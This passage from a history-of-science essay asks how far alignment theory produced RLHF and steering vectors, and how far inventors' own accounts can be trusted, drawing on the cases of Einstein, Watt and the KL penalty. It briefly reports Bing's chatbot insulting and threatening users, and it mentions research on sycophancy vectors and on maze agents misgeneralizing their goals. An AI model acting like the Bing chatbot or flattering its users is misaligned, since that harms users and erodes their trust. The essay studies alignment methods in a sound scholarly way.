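Both groups had ordinary engineering reasons for learning from preferences. Akrour et al. (2011) designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* for swarm robots. The designer of a swarm knows what it should do as a whole, but can't easily translate this into a reward for each robot, or demonstrate the behaviour personally. The German group wanted to free reinforcement learning from its dependence on numerical rewards. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) proposed learning from qualitative feedback as well. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observed that numerical rewards are often unavailable, or made up because the algorithm needs them. A doctor, for instance, may know that one course of treatment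 went better than another without knowing how many points to deduct for a death.

Kuhn's objection applies to these two methods. The German method ranked the actions available in a situation, while the French one ranked whole demonstrations of behaviour. They are the same discovery only if we describe it as learning from preferences instead of numbers, though that is the part of the idea that later researchers needed.

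The French version is much closer to RLHF. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a loop in which the robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better behaviour. The system chose its demonstrations to keep the number of rankings as low as possible. A couple of dozen were enough to get an underpowered car up a hill and to choose doses in a simulated cancer treatment, both small test problems.

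Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this debt, writing that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by the French group and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and two colleagues. They also list ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016.

Christiano and colleagues' own contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and changed the training to suit them. The French group had assumed that a behaviour's value was a weighted sum of simple features, which would not have been enough for video games played from the screen. Christiano and colleagues also replaced whole demonstrations with short clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as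 the French group with less than ten times as much human time. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, at the American minimum wage, about $36 in human labour.

A later change of name makes this ancestry harder to see. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, "RLHF" came into use only around 2021, at first for the same idea of learning from relative feedback, and Christiano's team had used the older term. Anyone who searches for "RLHF" will find mostly work by OpenAI and Anthropic, and could easily conclude that the method began there.

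### What alignment theory contributed

Alignment theorists did influence the 2017 paper. Its introduction mentions a robot that might satisfy its reward function without doing what people want, and connects this with recent worries about advanced AI. It cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote. On their own, such citations in an introduction would be weak evidence of influence.

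Christiano's own account is stronger evidence. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the views that led him to the work, which he says he already held in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it to favour the ones they rated highly. He contrasts this with trying to formally describe what humans value. He also expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people would be unable to judge the actions of a very capable system. He meant RLHF as a first step towards more elaborate schemes in which AI systems help people judge. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he called RLHF "the most basic thing you can do" and said he did not think it was the best approach.

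These are informal arguments, so they count as prior theory in the broad sense. They gave Christiano a reason to build something that he says most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. They also kept the work going. He wanted to apply the method to language models at once, but a prototype in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to expand. A company looking for a product would have had good reason to give up then. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI, hoping to start with RLHF and go on to debate between AI systems. He built up a larger team, which finished its first project with language models in 2019. Christiano says his original schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

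The theory is much harder to find in the algorithm. The paper does mention one formal model from the alignment literature, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot play a game. Both want to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Christiano and colleagues say that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of this model, but they say that they followed the basic approach of the French group. The model could help to explain why RLHF makes sense, but there is no sign that the team derived anything from it.

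Christiano's own theoretical work differed slightly from the 2017 algorithm. In 2016 he proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward in only some of its experiences. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that early discussions of this proposal were about absolute scores. The 2017 algorithm uses comparisons, mainly because the team found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Both the proposal and the algorithm were meant to work with little feedback, but TAMER had already dealt with that problem by predicting a trainer's judgements.

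Alignment theory contributed the problem, a motive to solve it, people who shared that motive, and the persistence to continue through two unpromising years. None of the algorithm's main parts was specific to the theory, since people who wanted better Tetris players, robot swarms or statistical methods had already developed each of them. The theory still counts as having produced the method, because Christiano's work began with the theoretical argument. It is unclear how much later the method would have appeared without that argument.

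### Whether someone else would have done it

The best-known argument about this took place in the comments under Christiano's 2023 essay. The incentives were unusual because Christiano was defending himself against critics who thought RLHF had sped up progress towards dangerous systems by making AI products more profitable. He deserved less blame if the method would have appeared anyway, and the critics wanted to show that it depended on him and his colleagues.

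Christiano wrote that people were definitely going to use RLHF sooner or later. He was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF", and gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, by himself.

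Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this example unconvincing. He said Schulman had safety motives too, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it mainly removed obstacles to selling AI. Schulman had co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano, so Habryka had good reason not to treat him as independent. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that neither descended from Christiano's work nor shared his views. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but he excluded it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also noted that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

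The shared-source objection applies to RLHF. By early 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all trained chatbots with the method. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he was a senior author of the paper on its chatbot, Sparrow. The three laboratories' use of RLHF is therefore better evidence that the idea spread with people than that its invention was close to inevitable.

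Habryka also complained that people who worked on RLHF used to tell him that quite likely nobody else would do the work. If they claim credit because the method depended on them, they can't escape blame by saying it didn't. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen and thought its value lay in reaching the next problem sooner. That position is consistent, but it commits him to accepting credit and blame for the same amount of time saved.

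Work from outside the large laboratories provides evidence of the kind Habryka asked for. An extension of TAMER to deep neural networks appeared in September 2017, three months after Christiano's paper, but much of the work was probably under way before June. Its developers wanted agents to learn faster with a trainer's help and had no alignment motive. The method still used scores instead of comparisons, but it used deep networks to learn human judgements.

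Researchers in natural language processing were also approaching the same method. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and two colleagues collected human ratings of 800 machine translations, trained a network to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward for further training of the translation system. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Florian Böhm and colleagues did something similar for summaries, using 2,500 human ratings. Their paper appeared about two weeks before the one on OpenAI's first RLHF project with language models. Some of Böhm's co-authors, at Darmstadt, had published a system in 2018 that learned from preferences between summaries and was called APRIL, like the French group's. The shared name suggests that they drew on preference-based reinforcement learning.

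Neither group working on language needed alignment theory to see the value of training on human feedback, because standard automatic scores for translations and summaries often disagree with human readers. But both published after Christiano's paper appeared in June 2017 and could have learned something from it. Their work is more clearly independent of OpenAI's work on language models than of the algorithm in Christiano's paper.

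In the 27 months between June 2017 and September 2019, at least three groups outside the alignment community found some way to train a deep network with a learned model of human judgements. That is one group every nine months. If all three would have done so without Christiano's paper, nine months is a reasonable guess at how much later the general idea would have appeared without it. If only the TAMER group was independent, the estimate rises to 27 months, though a rate based on one event could easily be wrong by a factor of several. In either case, the French and German work of 2011 makes a ten-year delay hard to believe.

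However, these groups reinvented a research technique, and Habryka was mostly concerned with products. OpenAI needed several more years and a lot of engineering to turn RLHF into a method that could train a commercial chatbot. No outside group is known to have been close to doing this before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Companies might also have met the same need without RLHF. Christiano thought that RLHF would have failed to spread only if cruder methods worked as well, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought people were excited mainly because it was easy to use and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka doubted this because he thought that good example conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave finer control over what a chatbot must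 not say. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening its users in February 2023, he cited it as a product made without RLHF. But Habryka didn't work at Microsoft and was guessing how it had trained Bing. Another commenter thought the training had simply been poor, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did.

A different critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. If the estimate above is about right, alignment theory brought the basic technique forward by several months to a few years, and probably had a larger effect on when laboratories first tried it on large language models. Christiano himself gave the best argument against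 the value of that head start. Most of the more ambitious research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only later, so people could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

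## Inventors' own accounts and the case of steering vectors

Much of the evidence about what theory contributed to RLHF came from Paul Christiano's own account of why he worked on it. Such testimony is the most direct evidence of how a method was produced, because only the inventor was there when the idea occurred. It is also weak evidence, because inventors forget things and have reasons to prefer one story to another. Even an inventor who remembers perfectly and has no motive to mislead may never have known where the idea came from.

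### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

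An older experiment they discuss is closer to invention. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one while reaching for the other. The best solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and most of them solved the problem within a minute. They usually said the answer had just come to them. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even when Maier pressed them. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help. These people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging had played any part.

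Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they often infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. These explanations are right whenever the real cause is also the plausible one. An engineer who has spent a year on a theory will naturally think of it as the source of her next idea, and may overlook a remark she heard in a corridor. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also suggest that an inventor who doesn't mention a theory could still have used it.

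However, inventing a method takes months, far longer than the few seconds people spent choosing stockings. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they do so during a task or straight afterwards. They mostly go wrong when someone asks them later for their reasons. An engineer who derives a formula on paper knows that she is using an equation. We should therefore trust inventors more about deliberate steps, such as a derivation, than about where the first idea came from.

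### Einstein and the Michelson experiment

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found no sign of that motion. Textbooks used to present Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, as his response to this result. The historian Gerald Holton examined the evidence in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment* (1969).

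Einstein's 1905 paper doesn't name Michelson. It opens with a puzzle about magnets and wires, and mentions only in general terms that attempts to detect the Earth's motion had failed. Einstein later gave conflicting accounts of what he knew and how it influenced him. In 1950 he told the physicist Robert Shankland that he had learned of Michelson's experiment only after 1905, and that older measurements of starlight and of light in moving water had been enough for him. In 1952 he told Shankland he wasn't sure when he had first heard of it. In 1954 he wrote that he couldn't remember whether he had known of it when he wrote the paper, and that it had not influenced him considerably. But at a dinner in 1931, with Michelson present, he had said that Michelson's work paved the way for relativity.

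Holton concluded that the experiment's role was so small and indirect that Einstein might have done the same work without it. He gave little weight to Einstein's speech because praising a host's experiment at dinner is not evidence of how Einstein had reasoned.

A letter that became widely available only after Holton wrote suggests that Einstein's memory was unreliable even on a simple point. In 1899 he told his future wife, Mileva Marić, that he had read an article by the physicist Wilhelm Wien. The article discussed the Michelson–Morley experiment, so Einstein had almost certainly read about the experiment six years before his paper, and what he told Shankland in 1950 was probably false. He could still have been right that the experiment hardly mattered to him, because the letter doesn't show what he made of it.

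### Watt, Black and the separate condenser

We have accounts of James Watt's most famous invention by the inventor, the theorist and a friend of both. The steam engines of the early 1760s followed Thomas Newcomen's design. They filled a cylinder with steam and then condensed it with a jet of cold water, which left a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. But the water also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

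Watt made instruments for Glasgow College, where Joseph Black was a professor. Black had discovered that water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns into steam, without getting any hotter, and he called this heat latent. Their friend John Robison believed the condenser had come from Black's theory. Robison edited Black's *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* after Black's death and dedicated them to Watt in 1803. The dedication refers to the improvements to the engine that "you profess to owe" to Black's instruction. Black had also claimed in the lectures that his discovery did good by suggesting the improvement to Watt.

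In an 1814 letter, *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, Watt said he had never professed to owe his improvements to Black's teaching. He was grateful to Black for teaching him about latent heat, but did not consider it the origin of his improvements. He also said that he had never attended Black's lectures, though Robison claimed he had, and that Robison had been away from Scotland for four years at the time.

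Before Watt heard of the theory of latent heat, he had noticed that steam heats water far more than the same weight of boiling water does. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), he ran steam into cold well water until the water was boiling hot and could condense no more. The water had grown in volume by only a sixth, so the steam had heated six times its own weight of water to boiling point. If the well water started at 50°F, each pound of steam had warmed six pounds of water by 162 degrees. A pound of boiling water, which is just as hot as the steam, would have warmed them by only 23. Watt asked Black about this, and Black explained latent heat to him.

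Watt wrote that the explanation helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed and how much steam it used, but did not lead to his improvements. For those he relied on two other facts, that steam condenses when it touches something cold and that water in a vacuum boils at less than 100°F. Any water left in a cylinder hotter than that would turn back into steam and spoil the vacuum. The cylinder therefore had to be cold to give a strong stroke and hot to avoid wasting steam, and meeting both requirements took two vessels.

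No step in this argument uses latent heat, so Watt could have reached the condenser as he said, but this doesn't prove that he did. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, which gives the theory more credit, Watt realised after talking to Black that he now understood enough to overcome the engine's basic inefficiency. Watt agreed that the conversation came before the invention, so the order of events doesn't favour either account.

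All three witnesses had a stake in the question. Robison was promoting his late teacher's book, Watt was protecting his reputation, and Black was helping a friend win a lawsuit when he wrote a testimonial for a patent trial in 1796–97. Watt quoted that testimonial, which called him the "sole inventor" of the improvement. It can be consistent with Black's other statements, because someone can be the sole inventor of a device that another man's theory suggested to him.

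Watt was about 78 when he wrote the letter, nearly half a century after the invention. He said he would have struggled to recall the details without notes he had made at the time or soon afterwards. He also named the exact facts he had used, and admitted that latent heat had been useful for calculation. These are good reasons to prefer his account to that of Robison, who relied on memory and was abroad during some of the events.

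Watt's account still doesn't show that he could have managed without science. He knew partly from the experiments of William Cullen, Black's mentor, that water boils at low temperatures in a vacuum. If we asked only about Black's theory, we would miss the earlier research that Watt freely acknowledged using.

### When to believe an inventor

These cases suggest four things to look for in an inventor's account.

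The first is whether the inventor wrote the account at the time, preferably before knowing that the method worked. The 1899 letter is better evidence of what Einstein had read than anything he said in the 1950s. Success also changes which influences an inventor is likely to remember, because people rarely ask about the theories behind a failed project.

An account should also specify which step the theory supplied. "The theory inspired me" could mean almost anything. Watt named two facts and said what followed from them, so anyone can check whether those facts are enough to lead to the condenser.

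An account is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Christiano and his colleagues, for example, gave up some claim to originality when they wrote that they had followed the French group's basic approach. The speaker's interest depends on the occasion. Christiano had reason to emphasise his influence when applying for funding and to play it down when critics blamed him for ChatGPT.

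Finally, there should be records that others can examine, such as dated notes, drafts, code or messages to colleagues. Watt's letter appeared in print only after his death, and its readers had to take his word for what his notes contained.

Few accounts do well on all four. Notes written at the time are often vague about the crucial step because the inventor doesn't yet know it is crucial. The most specific accounts tend to come years later, when someone asks. If an inventor tells the same story several times, the retellings count as only one piece of evidence, since each may be a memory of the one before.

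### How a steering vector works

Steering vectors change a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and a small team demonstrated a very simple version in 2023 on GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model passes a list of 1,600 numbers through its 48 layers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers.

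To make the model more loving, the team gave it the one-word prompt "Love" and recorded the numbers just before layer 6. They did the same with "Hate" and subtracted the second set from the first. Then they gave the model a new prompt, "I hate you because", let it run as far as layer 6, and added five times the difference to the numbers at the start of the prompt. The remaining layers ran as usual. If h stands for the activations on the new prompt, then the later layers received

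h + c(a₁ − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations for "Love" and "Hate", and c is 5. Suppose, for example, that one of the numbers is 3 for "Love", 1 for "Hate" and 10 for the new prompt. It becomes 10 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 20.

The unmodified model continued the sentence by calling the reader a coward, but when the team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it called the reader a wonderful person. Subtracting "Hate" matters because it removes much of what the two prompts have in common, such as being single English words. When the team added "Love" alone, even at twice the strength, the results were not very loving.

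The team chose most of their published examples as the best of three attempts, but they also made more systematic measurements. One used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A vector made from the word "weddings" lowered the model's perplexity on sentences about the wedding industry to 87.5% of its usual value and hardly changed it on sentences about shipping (99.4%). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence had a similar effect on the wedding sentences (89%) but raised perplexity on the shipping sentences to 113%.

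In an hour of searching, the team did not find a steering vector that made the model speak French. They also could not use a vector to make it follow a conditional instruction, such as saying a special phrase after the word "goose".

Steering has since proved useful, but it often does worse than putting the request in the prompt. When Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford compared ways of controlling two open models in *AxBench* (2025), prompting beat every steering method they tried. Turner's group at Google trained steering vectors that raised one version of Gemini's score on a test of truthfulness by more than 10%, but the vectors didn't beat well-chosen prompts on the next version, so the group ended the project.

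Steering looks more promising for tasks where prompting works poorly. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic found vectors for traits such as sycophancy. Adding such a vector during training made a model less likely to acquire the trait from bad training data, because the vector already supplied the trait and fitting the data required less change to the weights.

### From shard theory to the cheese vector

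Turner attributes his version of the method to shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope had set out in 2022. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that the theory compares the training of AI systems with the way people learn during their lives. It holds that rewards in training usually give an agent many separate values, or "shards", rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which the agent earned the rewards. A person might have one shard that responds to sweets and another that responds to the approval of friends, and a bakery window would activate only the first. Shard theory is conceptual, with little mathematics, and it makes loose predictions, for instance that one can tell from an agent's past rewards which goals it will pursue.

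An agent's weights stay fixed while it acts, but its activations change with the situation. If the agent had a single permanent goal, we would expect to find that goal in its weights, and changing the activations would mostly change what the agent believed about its surroundings. But if the situation determines which of several goals is active, as this theory holds, the activations should contain information about the active goal. Steering, which changes the activations, should therefore change what the agent pursues without any retraining.

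Julian Schulz, whose statement of this argument the team quoted, noted that it implies steering should be able to strengthen or weaken values a model already has, but would have more difficulty giving the model a goal that no shard contains.

Turner's team first tried the idea on one of the maze-playing networks from the first demonstration of goal misgeneralization, which had learned to head for a corner of the maze as well as for the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" as the agent played, it behaved as if the cheese weren't there. A second vector drew the agent towards the top-right corner, and the two vectors also worked when applied together.

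The choice of this agent is more closely tied to shard theory than the arithmetic is. Someone looking for separate goals that can be switched on and off would naturally want an agent pulled between two goals. The results only partly fit what the theory suggests. If the cheese vector controlled the strength of a cheese-seeking shard, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more strongly, but it had very little effect. The shard may already have been fully active. Subtracting the vector may also only have stopped the agent from perceiving the cheese, without changing its goals.

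### Turner's statements in order

Turner has described the origin of the method several times, and his statements differ in strength.

The earliest record is from January 2023, just after the cheese vector had worked on a few mazes. In it, Turner gave a 60% probability that the same technique could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, after some other vectors failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% on 9 March because he had seen further results and learned of related work.

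Turner's prediction is excellent evidence that he saw the method's potential early, because he wrote it before anyone on his team had tried the method on a language model. It is much weaker evidence of where the idea came from, because it mentions "values" but not shards, and Turner made it after the first experiment.

Turner's later summary of the record also shows how accounts can change over time. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the corresponding pattern in its activations. Turner then claimed credit for his foresight, and described the January entry as giving a 60% chance of the technique being a big deal for language models. The entry itself was more cautious, adding that whether the technique would work well, deeply or reliably was "another question entirely".

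In a 2023 discussion of the maze results, a reader said he couldn't see what the work had to do with shard theory. Turner replied that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without the theory, and that it had helped him throughout. He warned that he had not yet done "deep credit assignment", and thought a more careful answer would depend on his earlier written predictions and reasoning.

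Turner made this statement within months of the first experiment, admitted its limits, and suggested how to check it. But he was defending a theory he had helped develop, in reply to a reader who doubted its relevance. He was also not very specific, since he said that the theory led him to the project but not how it led to subtracting one set of activations from another.

Turner made a stronger claim in a later argument about whose theories had best predicted the behaviour of AI systems. He said that the steering vectors "were in fact derived using shard theory reasoning" and counted them as a strong prediction of his models. He was also more specific about the reasoning, which was about making shards more or less active by adding a direction to the network's internal state. But he had more to gain from the claim this time, because he was trying to win the argument, and he left out his earlier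 warning about credit.

"Derived" is also too strong a word for how steering vectors relate to shard theory. The theory gives a reason to look for goals in the activations, but it doesn't imply that the difference between two sets of activations will isolate a goal, or that one can add this difference elsewhere without breaking the rest of the model. Turner's team said they were surprised the technique worked at all, which suggests they hadn't derived it.

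Turner gave his most convincing account in January 2025, on a page of his website where he lists his mistakes. Explaining why he had wrongly expected steering vectors to make models more truthful in general, he said he had come up with the cheese vector because he was trying to change the "activation strength" of the agent's cheese-seeking shard. He wrote this two years later, but the account is specific, and this time the connection did not make shard theory look good. Turner took the disappointing results as slight evidence against the theory, which makes sense only if he thought it had led him to expect better ones. In the same entry he wrote that he had "(re?)discovered" steering vectors.

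These statements make it likely that Turner was thinking about shards when he had the idea. But they all come from one person, and Maier's experiment suggests he could have been mistaken about the source. Turner had been working on shard theory for months, so he would have found it a plausible source for the cheese vector whether or not it was the real one. He could have forgotten an older technique he had seen somewhere, just as Maier's subjects overlooked the swinging cord. In a discussion on AXRP of how minds form goals, Pope said that introspection provides some evidence, but that one shouldn't necessarily believe its literal results.

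### Steering without shard theory

Older techniques that could have prompted the idea were easy to find. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues showed that when a network represents words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Most people who work on language models know this result.

Image researchers had used the same arithmetic to control what a network produces. In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), Tom White described a "smile vector" for a network that generates faces. He averaged the network's internal representations of smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces that weren't smiling. Adding the result to a new face made it smile, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector also made faces look less masculine, because the women in his photographs smiled more often than the men. White corrected this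 by balancing the two groups.

White's procedure is nearly the same as Turner's, and White needed no theory about how agents form goals to devise it. It differs mainly in that White averaged over many labelled pictures instead of using a single pair of prompts, and worked on an image generator instead of the middle layers of a language model.

Nishant Subramani and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). Without changing the weights of a small version of GPT-2, they adjusted a vector until adding it to the activations made the model produce a chosen sentence. They then added and subtracted such vectors to change a text's sentiment. Both the term "steering vector" and the practice of adding one to a language model's activations were therefore in print before Turner's team published their GPT-2 post. Turner's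 team acknowledged this work in the post and claimed only to be the first to steer a language model this way with vectors found without optimization.

Other researchers were also getting close to that version. *Inference-Time Intervention*, by Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard, appeared in June 2023, less than a month after the GPT-2 results. Li's team found the parts of a language model whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and shifted those activations towards truth as the model answered. This raised one model's score on a test of truthfulness from about 33% to 65%. The team compared several ways of choosing the direction, and the best was to subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true ones, as White had done with smiles.

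Li's team could have read about the maze agent in March, but Li had already changed a network's behaviour by editing its activations in 2022. He altered how a model trained on the board game Othello represented the state of the board. His work grew out of interpretability research, and nothing in it depends on shard theory.

*Representation Engineering*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, followed in October 2023 and used similar contrasts to control traits such as honesty. It is weaker evidence of independent invention because Zou's team knew about Turner's method and compared their own with it.

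Turner's own description of the maze project suggests that the idea was easy to come up with. In the passage that contains his early predictions, he wrote that the cheese vector was easy to find and that the team had "immediately tried the dumbest, easiest first approach". This makes the discovery look less impressive, but it is not clearly a statement against interest, because it supported his argument that if such a crude method worked so well, a simple approach might also remove deception from advanced systems. The remark also leaves the role of shard theory unclear. A team without the theory might have tried the same thing because it was easy, or it might have seemed easy to Turner only because he knew from the theory where to look.

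### How much credit shard theory deserves

Shard theory probably helped to produce Turner's version of steering. The theory was public before the experiment, Turner was working on it at the time, and he named it as his reason within months and again when the connection was embarrassing. It seems to have contributed the idea of looking for goals in the activations, and it shaped the choice of the maze agent. But nothing in the procedure itself is specific to shard theory, and White's paper had included the same subtraction, scaling and addition seven years earlier.

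The method itself depends much less on the theory. By early 2023 people had added vectors to the activations of image generators and language models, and Li's team reached a similar method by another route within months. As with RLHF, so many groups doing similar work at about the same time implies that the method would have arrived soon anyway. Without shard theory, researchers would probably have been steering language models with simple differences of activations by the end of 2023. They might have started with averages over many examples instead of a single pair of prompts, and they might have taken longer to try steering an agent's goals.

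Turner has complained that people who work on steering do not cite his team enough. He may well be right, since the team showed that a few minutes' work on a pair of prompts could achieve results for which others had needed an optimization procedure. But those citations would credit the team's experiments, and only part of that credit belongs to shard theory.

Turner's notes from before January 2023 could strengthen the case that shard theory led him to steering vectors. An entry from before the first cheese vector, in which he reasoned from shards to subtracting activations, would be better evidence than anything he has said since. It would not affect the question of whether the method depended on the theory, which rests on what White, Subramani and Li did without him.

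## Explanations added afterwards and the case of the KL penalty

Alex Turner credited a theory he had been working on before his experiment. Other theories are connected to a method only after it has been invented, sometimes by people who had no part in inventing it. Post hoc rationalization means presenting a theory that someone found or applied afterwards as if it had led to the method. An honest later explanation may use the same theory, and even the same equations, as long as nobody claims that the inventors worked from it.

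The KL penalty is a good case for distinguishing theory that led to a method from explanations added afterwards. It is a term in RLHF that keeps a language model close to the base model it started from. People have justified it in several ways, and some in the alignment community regard it as a version of the quantilizer, a MIRI design that David Manheim offered as an example of useful theory.

### Why the order matters

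In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe a common form of post hoc rationalization in science: presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along. Kerr objected to the pretense, not to forming a hypothesis late and saying so. Some psychologists had learned this pretense as good style. In a popular guide, Daryl Bem told them to write the article that made the most sense after seeing the results, not the one they had planned.

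Presenting a later explanation as a prediction can mislead readers, even though a hypothesis fits the data equally well whenever someone thought of it. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained why in 2004 with two imaginary scientists. Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie might have overfitted, like someone who draws a curve with ten adjustable coefficients through ten points. Such a curve can always pass through all ten, but it may miss an eleventh badly. Penny's success is evidence that she avoided this mistake. But if we can see that Annie also took care to avoid it, for instance by preferring simpler curves, Penny's advantage can disappear.

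On this view, whether the theory came before the data is indirect evidence about how the theorist worked, and it matters less when we can check the work directly. A mathematical proof about an existing method has no coefficients to adjust, though the theorist still chose its assumptions.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists failing to distinguish explanation from speculation as one of four bad habits in machine-learning papers. Its examples include internal covariate shift, the idea behind batch normalization. It praises the 2014 dropout paper for labelling its evolutionary analogy as motivation. Presenting speculation as explanation is related to HARKing but differs from it, because an untested idea may well be the inventors' real reason for the method.

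### Signs of a late arrival

Suppose the Leeds laboratory had found its flattery penalty by trial and error, and the mathematical model of flattery first appeared in the third version of its paper. Anyone who compared the versions would suspect that the model was added afterwards. The suspicion would be stronger if the model could justify a penalty that shrinks over a long conversation just as well as one that grows, because the engineers could not then have used it to decide which to build.

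Who gives the credit also matters. If the theorist's colleagues say that the penalty came from the model, but the Leeds team never mentions the model and names another source, the team's account is usually more reliable. None of these signs is conclusive, because authors sometimes cut theory from a short first version or forget influences. But if a theory shows all of them, crediting it with the method requires strong evidence from elsewhere.

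### What the penalty does

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines it as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible outcome x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, away from a fair coin.

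Let π₀ be the base model and π the model in training. RLHF usually looks for the π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β D(π‖π₀),

which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets it pursue reward. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a lively one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the lively answer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, and its probability becomes 0.27/(0.9 + 0.27), or 23%. With β = 0.5 it becomes 45%, and with β = 0.1 it is nearly 100%.

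### From melodies to language models

The penalty reached RLHF from a project on computer music. In 2016 Natasha Jaques was an intern with Magenta, a Google team that trained networks to write melodies one note at a time. The melodies were dull, and in one network's output 63% of the notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. Jaques wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach the network rules from a book on counterpoint, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps.

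She described the method that November in Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016). A network that cared only about the rules might find a simple tune that exploited them. She therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and used the probability it gave each note as part of the reward. If a is the next note, s is the melody so far and p is the frozen network's probability, the reward was

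log p(a | s) + r(a, s)/c,

where r scores the note against the rules and c sets how much the rules count.

In a passage for mathematically inclined readers, Jaques related this reward to stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems that behave partly at random, and found that the two did not quite match. The KL divergence between the new network π and the frozen network p is the average of log π − log p, but her reward contained only the log p part. It lacked the entropy term, which favours variety, and without that term the best policy always plays the single best note in each situation. She wrote that this "led us to implement" two more versions of the method that included the full KL divergence.

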